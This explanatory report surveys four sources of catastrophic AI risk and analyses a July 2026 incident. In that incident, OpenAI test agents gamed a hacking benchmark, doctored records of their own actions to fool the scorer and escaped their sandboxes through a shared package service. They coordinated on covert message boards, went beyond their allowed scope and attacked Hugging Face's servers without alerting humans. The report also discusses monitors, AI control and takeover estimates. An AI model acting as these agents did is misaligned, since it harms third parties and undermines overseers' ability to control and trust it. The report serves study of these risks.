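# Main sources of catastrophic AI risk: loss of control, security failures, coordination failures and misaligned values

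## What are the four proposed sources of catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of a society or the whole world. Most of the debate concerns general-purpose systems, which can do many kinds of task, and the more capable successors that companies are trying to build. People who take the risk seriously usually trace it to one of four sources. They fear that humans will lose control of AI systems, that weak security will let criminals access the systems or let the systems escape, that competition will make companies and states reckless, or that the systems (or the people who command them) will have bad values. People disagree about which source to tackle first, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because they treat the four as alternatives of the same kind.

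An AI *model* is a program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. What it has learned is stored in its *model weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies the file containing the weights can run the model on other machines without the developer's filters and monitoring. An *agent* is a model that takes actions over many steps to complete a task, for instance by running code or handing parts of the job to other agents. *Frontier developers* are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. There are few of them, partly because of the cost. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

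Bengio and colleagues define *alignment* as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They add that these may be the intentions, values or norms of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. A system can therefore satisfy one of these groups while defying another, which becomes important when users intend harm.

The word "catastrophic" has no agreed threshold. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives as examples several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the word for events that affect about a tenth of the world's population, roughly 800 million people, and that still allow recovery. An AI-assisted attack that killed five million people and left the rest of the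 world largely untouched would be catastrophic by Chin's definition but not by Grey and Segerie's. The choice of threshold therefore affects how dangers are ranked.

*Existential* risk is the risk of a catastrophe that allows no recovery. Extinction is the clearest case, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also includes a permanent dystopia. Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, whereas Grey and Segerie treat it as a separate, more severe category. Treating it as a subset is more practical, since nobody can tell in advance whether recovery from a given disaster will be possible.

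### The four sources, with an example of each

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct important AI systems. For example, an agent that helps run a cloud-computing company might copy itself onto outside servers, with new copies starting up faster than engineers can find and delete them. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Control can also be lost gradually, if managers and officials hand one decision after another to AI systems until no institution can take those decisions back. Chin lists sudden and gradual loss of control as two risks.

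*Misaligned values* are goals or dispositions that lead an AI system to act against what its developers and users intend. ("Values" does not imply consciousness or feelings.) In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted its training but was not the one the researchers intended. In other cases, the objective the agent is trained on is itself flawed. In 2016, an OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game could score more by circling and hitting the same three targets than by finishing the race, so it kept circling even as it crashed and set its boat on fire. This is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. A more worrying disposition is *power-seeking*,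 which means acquiring access, resources or influence because they help with almost any goal.

A *security failure* occurs when defenders fail to keep thieves, saboteurs and misusers out of an AI system, or fail to keep an agent inside the limits they have set for it. Theft of a model's weights is an example of the first kind. The second kind occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from an internal environment that *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as supposedly secure.

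A *coordination failure* occurs when each developer or state does what suits it best and all end up with more risk than they would choose together. Suppose two companies would both like six more months to test their new models. Neither will wait alone, because the other would take its customers, so both release early. States face the same choice when waiting could lose them a military advantage. The prospect of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, makes rushing more tempting because a small lead might turn into a large one. It also makes rushing more dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, warns that such a feedback loop would leave very little time to notice problems and react.

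### One outcome and three conditions

Loss of control is an outcome, while security failures, coordination failures and misaligned values are conditions that might lead to it or to some other disaster. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report) (2024)* has useful terms for this distinction: a risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, while a "cross-cutting risk factor" is a condition that contributes to several risks at once.

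Bengio and colleagues say loss of control requires three things: an AI system with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The other sources of risk can contribute to these conditions. Misaligned values can create the propensity, but so can a person who orders the system to escape. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are and what access and permissions the AI system has. Competition can push companies to grant wide permissions and skimp on safeguards, and a security failure can give a system access that nobody granted.

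Each of the three conditions can also exist without loss of control, and without the other two.

Hendrycks and colleagues observe that an agent with an unintended goal is not necessarily a problem as long as people have enough power to block its harmful actions. Shah and colleagues base a line of defence on this idea. They would treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does, much as a bank would with a clerk who might be stealing. If these measures work, a failure of alignment need not lead to severe harm.

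An obedient AI system could still be used in a coup. A general might order it to plan the operation, track the opposition and fly the drones. This would be a *power grab*, the use of AI by a person or small group to take control of a state or company without legitimate authority. It could happen even if nobody had stolen the system, competition had not rushed its release, and the general had full control of it. The result could be permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that dictatorships have often fallen at moments of weakness, such as the dictator's death, and that AI systems could help a regime survive such moments.

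Weak security can be enough to cause mass death. Hendrycks and colleagues tell a hypothetical story in which a biotechnology company shares a model with approved researchers. The model works as its makers intended, but it leaks within weeks, and an extremist group uses it to design a virus that kills millions.

Competition can also cause harm through systems that are secure and do what their owners want. Two rival armies might each automate their retaliation to keep pace with the other, and a minor clash could then become a war before any officer could intervene. This is arguably also a loss of control, but neither army could have removed the danger by fixing its own system's values.

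Loss of control does not require misaligned values. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, an open-source project turned it into an agent instructed to "destroy humanity". The agent, ChaosGPT, collected material on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets but could do little else. A far more capable agent with the same instructions might escape everyone's control, including its creator's, while still pursuing the goal its creator set.

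Loss of control can happen without any particular one of the three conditions, but something has to cause it, whereas weak security or fierce competition can persist for years while people stay in charge. Two people who disagree about whether loss of control or competition is the greatest danger may only be choosing between a result and its cause, since they may both believe that racing leads developers to release systems they cannot control.

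### Whose values?

The phrase "self-interested or misaligned values" is also ambiguous because it can refer to the values of AI systems or of people. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider both possibilities for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all mental work. They argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans.

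Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. Training a system to follow instructions more faithfully makes it more useful to everyone who gives it instructions, including the general in the example above. They argue that some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid increasing the risk of misuse, but for the techniques now in use, they look to other protections, especially good governance.

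If they are right, progress on one problem can worsen the other, and a single heading for "bad values" would hide that trade-off. The two therefore need to be examined and named separately. In this report, *misaligned values* are those of AI systems, and *selfish human aims* are the bad aims of people, whether terrorists, heads of state or chief executives of frontier developers.

### How the main classifications sort the same dangers

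In 2019, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, tried to list all the sources of that risk. Dai listed 26 in a couple of hours and asked readers what was missing. The list was meant to be complete enough that if none of the listed things happened, humanity would have avoided most of the existential risk from AI, as far as anyone could tell. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for forecasts of AI progress, became a co-author in January 2020, and by August 2021 the list had grown to 35 sources. Some are mundane, such as a misplaced minus sign. Others are political, and many are philosophical, including errors about ethics and the suffering of simulated minds.

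Later authors preferred a few large categories. Hendrycks and colleagues have four, each matched to a type of cause: malicious use (intentional), AI race (environmental), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Shah and colleagues also have four, sorted mainly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The adversary is the user in *misuse* and the AI system in *misalignment*. *Mistakes* have no adversary, and in *structural risks* no single party is at fault. Bengio and colleagues have three: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which cover effects of widespread AI use on work and human autonomy.

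| | Dai's list (2019, later extended) | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control** | Several entries, some sudden and some gradual | Rogue AIs; also AI race, where people cede control | Inside misalignment, when active and unintended | Its own heading, under malfunctions |
| **Misaligned values** | Many entries, such as wrongly specified or wrongly learned goals | Rogue AIs | Misalignment | One contributor to loss of control |
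| **Security failure** | No entry for theft or break-out | Organizational risks, which include leaks and theft | No area of its own; security is a defence | A risk factor |
| **Coordination failure** | The first two entries: too little time for safety, too little global coordination | AI race | Structural risks | A market failure and an obstacle to managing risk |
| **Selfish human aims** | Mostly later additions, on power in few hands and on easier mass destruction | Malicious use, by small groups or by governments and companies | Misuse, if the user defies the developer | Malicious use |
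| **Main gap** | Security; a map of which entries cause which | A line between bad values and loss of control | Developers who misuse their own systems | A heading for power grabs |

The schemes in the table differ most on where they place competition. Hendrycks and colleagues make it a full category, while Grey and Segerie, whose main categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, call it a "risk amplifier" that makes every category worse. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of scope because they describe them as a much bigger category than the others, one that often calls for new norms or institutions and that a developer is therefore badly placed to address. They also leave out mistakes, but because they expect less severe harm from them, given ordinary safety engineering. Their scheme groups dangers by the remedies a developer can apply rather than ranking them, so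 leaving out structural risks does not imply that they are minor.

The definitions used by Shah and colleagues also leave out the case in which the leaders of a frontier developer use their own model to seize power. Misuse means that a user causes harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment means that the AI system does. Here the model does what its developer intends, so neither definition applies. The event is not a mistake either, and it fits poorly under structural risks because a change in a few people's behaviour could have prevented it. They acknowledge that their areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive, but a developer has little incentive to look for this missing case.

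The categories overlap in every scheme. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights. This is both misalignment and misuse, and in the terms used above it is also a security failure. After surveying the literature, Chin finds the usual categories "fairly subjective" and proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions instead, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether humans or AI systems cause it, and whether one agent or many are involved.

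Dai noted at the start that some entries on the list are subcategories or causes of others. For example, too little global coordination (entry 2) leads to too little time and money for safety (entry 1), and too little time makes it more likely that a system with wrongly learned goals goes into use (entry 3). One catastrophe could therefore fall under all three entries. The number of entries on a theme also doesn't indicate its importance, because Dai often listed a source separately just to draw attention to it.

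Some entries on the list cause others, so the value of fixing one depends on both its causes and its effects. Better coordination might reduce a dozen technical dangers, and a reliable alignment method might make a race much less dangerous. Ranking the entries by danger would be enough to set priorities only if they were independent. Dai suggested turning the list into a graph. Arrows from cause to effect would help, but setting priorities would also require a rough idea of how often competition cuts safety work short, how often rushed work leaves a system with dangerous goals, and how often people fail to stop such a system in time.

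## What caused the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person had told them to. The attack is a good test case because people can use much the same facts to blame the agents' values, OpenAI's security, its management or the race between companies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security issue and later as the work of models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

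### How a test became a break-in

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve secret data called a flag. OpenAI runs the test to learn how well its models can hack before it decides what safeguards they need, so it switches off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which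 the public can use. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work in teams.

Each agent had its own sandbox, a virtual computer that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet and from the other agents. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes connect to a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could connect to the internet.

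Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. The next day, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the package service, and other agents found it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They assigned each other work, with one agent sending hundreds of assignments. They also passed notes to successors when their time was running out, and agreed on words for claiming a job or vetoing another agent's plan.

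On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Early on 11 July agents used a flaw in Hugging Face's systems to obtain confidential data, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on its production servers. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours.

The attack shrank before anyone at OpenAI noticed it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

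### The damage and the missed warnings

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. They copied a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. They also took over another organisation's application on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base. Between 13 and 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained control of a research cluster there. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

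The attack was far from a catastrophe by any of the thresholds described earlier. It was also not a loss of control in the strict sense used by Bengio and colleagues, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down once it knew about them, although it did not know for several days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after an alert about its own network.

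There had been signs since the spring:

| Date (2026) | What agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note in the package service, asking others for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package service | At about this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
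| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the package service | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the package service | Responders removed shared credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board |
| 7–8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and built a new message board | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
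| 19–20 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's own network | Responders investigated an alert, stopped ExploitGym and contacted Hugging Face |

The advice of 27 June is the hardest to excuse, because the responders had worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network, and they still let the run continue. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage and decided whether to restart the tests did not realise that the message board existed or that it mattered.

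OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, is a stronger claim. An earlier response might also have failed, as the one in early July did when agents got back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

### What the outside investigators could examine

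The three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate. Nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI had restricted access to the research model, so they could not query it.

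These limits affect the dispute over causes because readers can learn far more from the two documents about the agents' failings than about anyone else's. There is plenty of independent evidence about what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it, but the main evidence about the network's design and the decisions of OpenAI's staff is the company's own account.

Even the evidence on the agents is partly second-hand. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long, and most of the reading was done by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that Sol made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR found no case of Sol lying but is not confident it would have noticed one. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though METR says nothing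 important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes a gap.

METR took no payment, only free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from allowing outside investigations. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Misaligned values

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, including cheating. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that it had taught the research model to cheat in this way. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no way to set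 the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply, although the overall rate stayed roughly flat. This is good evidence that the dispositions existed before the July test, but weaker evidence that the rewarded cheats produced them, because nobody has published a comparison with a similar model trained without those rewards.

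The dispositions had many chances to affect the agents' behavior in ExploitGym, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to end up on the board. The agents kept looking for another way to pass when a conscientious contractor would have reported that the job was impossible.

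The agents knew the rules. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in its reasoning. Another noted that the attack was out of scope and went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Scruples had a small effect. One agent refused to join what it called malicious activity. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it regarded this as social engineering, though it was probably taking part in the hacking itself.

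The attack was also pointless. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to work out every flag by cheating, but many of them wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

OpenAI stresses that the agents were searching Hugging Face for solutions to the exercises, while METR thinks most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI classifier found that 97 were interested in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. Either motive is consistent with reward hacking. Some agents also altered records of their own actions, which METR believes they did mainly to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

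Reward hacking does not fully explain the attack. Many agents risked their own scores to help the others by volunteering for experiments that could wreck their runs. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have let another agent go first. OpenAI attributes this behavior to teamwork training carrying over to settings where agents were supposed to work alone. If so, the attack came partly from cooperativeness that OpenAI had wanted in other settings.

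The agents also showed some power-seeking. METR's classifier found that 66 of the 100 agents had a broad interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. Nothing in either document suggests that the agents wanted power for its own sake or wished anyone harm.

Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that many people who work on AI safety saw the attack as the kind of "warning shot" they had long expected. OpenAI also used the phrase. Yet its technical report describes the attack as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of events, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. The word "outlier" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own timeline. Agents had been improvising message boards since May, on unrelated tasks.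 On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service.

### Weak security

Many security engineers see the attack as an ordinary security failure. If agents must not communicate or reach the internet, an engineer should not connect them all to one service that they can write to and that can itself reach the internet. These engineers consider the quality of the agents' reasoning irrelevant, because a sandbox with such a connection does not isolate the agents.

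OpenAI's technical report supports their basic claims. The company had given the agents shared credentials for the package service, and in May the agents used them to set up the first message board without exploiting any vulnerability. METR adds that, as far as it understands, the software's makers had not explicitly designed it to keep users apart. After the attack, OpenAI cut the sandboxes off from the service and later removed it from that environment. It could presumably have done so earlier, with some loss of convenience.

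The agents later relied on several previously unknown flaws in the package service, so OpenAI could not have stopped them by keeping the software up to date. But engineers have long designed systems on the assumption that any single part may fail. OpenAI now accepts that each protection needs several others behind it that do not depend on it.

Hugging Face also had security weaknesses. The agents found flaws in its production systems, and 14 of its users' credentials were in a public dataset. These weaknesses have received much less attention than OpenAI's mistakes, perhaps because Hugging Face was the victim, but they matter for prevention because outside companies cannot rely on every AI developer to contain its agents.

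Better monitoring is another remedy. OpenAI now has AI models read the written reasoning of agents during training and testing, and it says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitors for this sort of behaviour after studying the incident. An alert also did go off on 27 June, but the people who investigated it carried on despite understanding much of what was happening.

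### Decisions by management

That decision is the best evidence for people who blame the company rather than its network or its agents. Nguyen and co-authors argue in Tech Policy Press that talk of "rogue" agents hides management's responsibility. Archer (2026) also rejects the word in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. Gyges (2026) argues in *AI Isn’t That Dangerous* that "rogue" AI is really AI that someone forgot to turn off or was not watching, and that the solution is to make people watch it, as they do with airlines and banks.

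People at OpenAI chose to run the test without the usual safeguards and to give some agents far larger reasoning budgets than customers get. They used a set of tasks whose creators had estimated that about 30–40% of the targets could not be exploited in the intended way. They restarted the tests on 7 July, two days after finding that someone or something had gained administrator access to the package service. Each choice had a reason. For example, a test of a model's full abilities has to remove some restraints on the model, but removing them makes it more important to contain the model securely.

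OpenAI's planned reforms also suggest that its staff lacked clear rules. The company is defining which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response and who may pause a run. If responders cannot conclusively dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

On at least three occasions between late May and early July, staff looked at what agents were doing and misjudged it, so Gyges's version goes too far in suggesting that people simply forgot about them. Requiring people to watch the agents would not have been enough unless they also understood what they saw, and this was a new kind of event. A security responder trained to look for intruders might reasonably assume that odd traffic from a hacking test was a normal part of the test.

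Blaming management also competes less directly with the other diagnoses than its supporters suggest, because managers answer for both the design of the network and the training that rewarded cheating. Holding them responsible settles who should pay and who should change, which is why Nguyen and co-authors' point matters for law, but it doesn't settle whether managers should spend the next million dollars on sandboxes or on alignment.

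### Competition

The evidence that competition led OpenAI to keep the tests running is circumstantial. OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for the advice of 27 June and does not explain why two days were enough before the restart. Competitive pressure would be a natural explanation, because a company that fears falling behind will be reluctant to stop a test over odd network traffic and will want its researchers back at work soon after an outage.

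Caution takes time and computing power. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the attack, and Fortune reports that the company's new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. A rival that skipped such controls could do more training with the same chips. This gives every developer a motive to skip the controls until something goes wrong, but it doesn't show that this motive influenced any particular decision.

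Other explanations fit equally well. The responders may have thought the problem was minor, or the person on call may not have felt entitled to stop an expensive run. A company with no rivals could make either mistake. Internal messages from late June and early July might show which explanation is right. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices behind its response.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

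Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", whose risks societies can manage much as they have managed those of earlier technologies. In September 2026 they tried to reconcile the two camps in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They write that most security practitioners see companies neglecting basic precautions, whereas most of the AI safety community sees an alignment crisis that will deepen as agents learn to reason covertly.

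Kapoor and Narayanan see the recent incidents primarily as security failures and say that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they disagree with engineers who think that thirty-year-old methods are enough. They want to expand work on *AI control*, which means keeping a system from doing harm even if its goals are bad. The plan by Shah and colleagues to treat a model as an untrusted insider is an example. Kapoor and Narayanan regard control as an unsolved problem that will need steady investment as agents improve. They expect an extra dollar spent on control to achieve more than an extra dollar spent on alignment.

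They also dispute the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They would rather identify particular dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. And they want governments to make companies liable for what their agents do, with standards for how companies organise themselves as a way to slow reckless development. (Others responded to the incidents with calls for a slowdown in AI development itself.)

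The two admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing, before a model reaches the public, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. But they think the attack supports another of their claims, that dangerous behaviour will come to light gradually. The agents were still far from causing serious harm, and bad at hiding what they had done, when their misconduct became public.

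That last argument is less reassuring than it sounds. Investigators could reconstruct the attack in such detail because the agents wrote down their reasoning in more or less readable English, and the safety community fears that later agents will not. The misconduct also came to light slowly, and a late warning may not be enough if an attack is larger. Agents were using message boards for more than two months before OpenAI's leaders understood what was going on, and Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI, first made the attack public.

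Their preference for control over alignment is easier to defend, at least for laboratory tests. OpenAI can decide this week what a sandbox connects to, but nobody knows how to train a model that never cheats. Control is harder to apply to agents that customers use for real work, because many of them need access to the internet and other people's systems.

### Would the attack have happened without each cause?

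The attack would not have happened if the agents had stopped when they recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. It also would not have happened, at least that week, if the sandboxes had given the agents no way to reach each other or the internet. OpenAI's management could have prevented it by stopping the run on 27 June and keeping the company's hacking tests off until someone understood the message board, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face would then not have been running. It is unknown whether competition was also a cause, because nobody outside OpenAI can say what it would have decided without rivals.

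At least three causes therefore pass the test, but it cannot rank them. Assigning 50% of the blame to the agents' values and 30% to the network makes no sense if removing either one would have prevented the whole attack. The model's ability also passes. A weaker model with the same dispositions, on the same network, would not have found a string of unknown flaws in other people's software. Hardly anyone blames ability, since it is what OpenAI was trying to build and measure. Bengio and colleagues list three requirements for loss of control: capability, propensity and opportunity. All three were present here on a small scale.

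The test can also wrongly rule out a cause. Agents had set up a different message board about five hours before the one they used for the attack. If OpenAI had blocked only the second, the agents might have used the first instead. Neither board would then count as necessary, although the attack depended on the agents having some way to communicate. The same problem arises with the agents' several routes to the internet. Testing flaws one at a time makes each look harmless, so it is better to ask what would have happened without any shared channel at all.

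The answer also depends heavily on whether the question is about this attack or attacks of this kind. Many small changes would have protected Hugging Face in July, but far fewer would have kept agents from eventually attacking someone. The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the routes that responders knew about, and agents found new ones almost at once. Cutting off the package service entirely was a more reliable fix because it did not depend on predicting the next flaw.

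OpenAI's evidence on the models' values comes from a test it built after the attack, which measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround its models in commercial products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The models' tendency to break in was therefore not fixed, and a page of instructions might have held back most of the agents. That may not have been enough, because a hundredfold cut would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers, and the break-in depended on discoveries that a handful of agents made and the others copied.

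## Could people lose control of AI systems?

OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face once it knew what they were doing. People who fear loss of control think developers might not be able to shut down a more capable system.

Definitions of loss of control differ on how severe the situation must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares several. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By that wording, the July attack was arguably a brief loss of control, although it does not meet Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition. The case for putting loss of control ahead of other dangers depends on the stricter definition.

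Barrett and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people in charge, from passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising it. The arguments for urgency are mostly about the active form.

### Why some people put it first

One reason to worry about losing control of AI systems is that the harm may be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts a loss of human influence as permanent only if there is no realistic way to restore it. Survivors of a terrible pandemic could still rebuild their institutions and pass new laws, but people who had lost control of most computers, factories and weapons to AI systems might be unable to regain it.

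Loss of control could also leave people unable to correct other mistakes. Patching software, prosecuting a reckless company and signing a treaty all require people to be in charge. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts AI systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. A system that sought power would work against the people trying to contain it.

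The third reason is speed. Software can copy itself much faster than institutions can respond, and AI systems that help build their successors might improve faster still. People would then have few chances to learn from small failures before a large one.

These reasons are about how bad loss of control would be, not how likely it is. Other disasters could also be permanent, such as a virus that killed everyone or, possibly, a dictatorship with loyal AI police. Ranking loss of control first therefore requires some estimate of its probability.

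### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt at such an estimate. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These are the "strategic systems" in the table. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, with 2070 as the deadline.

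| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
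| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% but did not give new figures for the separate premises.

The first premise is nearly settled. Agents can work for days and break into well-run companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The third property, an understanding of power, is the least certain. The July agents collected credentials in case they became useful later, but gave little thought to the people who could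 stop them.

The second premise now looks safe to accept too. Carlsmith gave it a 20% chance of being false, mainly because planning might prove unnecessary if collections of specialised tools could handle most tasks. Developers now compete to sell agents that plan. If the first two premises are certain and the other figures stay the same, the product of the probabilities rises to about 10%.

Carlsmith was much less sure of the third premise. Ordinary testing might reveal most dangerous systems, and training against visible power-seeking might prevent much of it. But a system might pretend to be safe, or managers might use one they knew was risky. The July attack makes the premise more plausible because both models involved ignored limits they understood. There is also evidence against it, such as OpenAI's preliminary finding that the instructions and software in its products could cut break-ins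 more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely" in the models it covers, but lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Raising the probability of this premise from 40% to 60% and treating the first two as certain would give about 15% overall.

The trillion dollars in the fourth premise is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. The July attack caused far less damage, and the highest outside estimate of the cost of the computing used in OpenAI's investigation is less than one 60,000th of that amount. Carlsmith doubted this premise partly because he expected smaller incidents to come first and thought people might respond well to them. Smaller incidents have now happened, but it is too early to judge the response.

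Carlsmith gave several reasons why warnings might not be enough. Penalising a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will catch, so incidents could become rarer while the danger grows. Some companies may carry on even when everyone knows about the problem. Carlsmith cited climate change, which continues to worsen even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about the problem in the 1980s.

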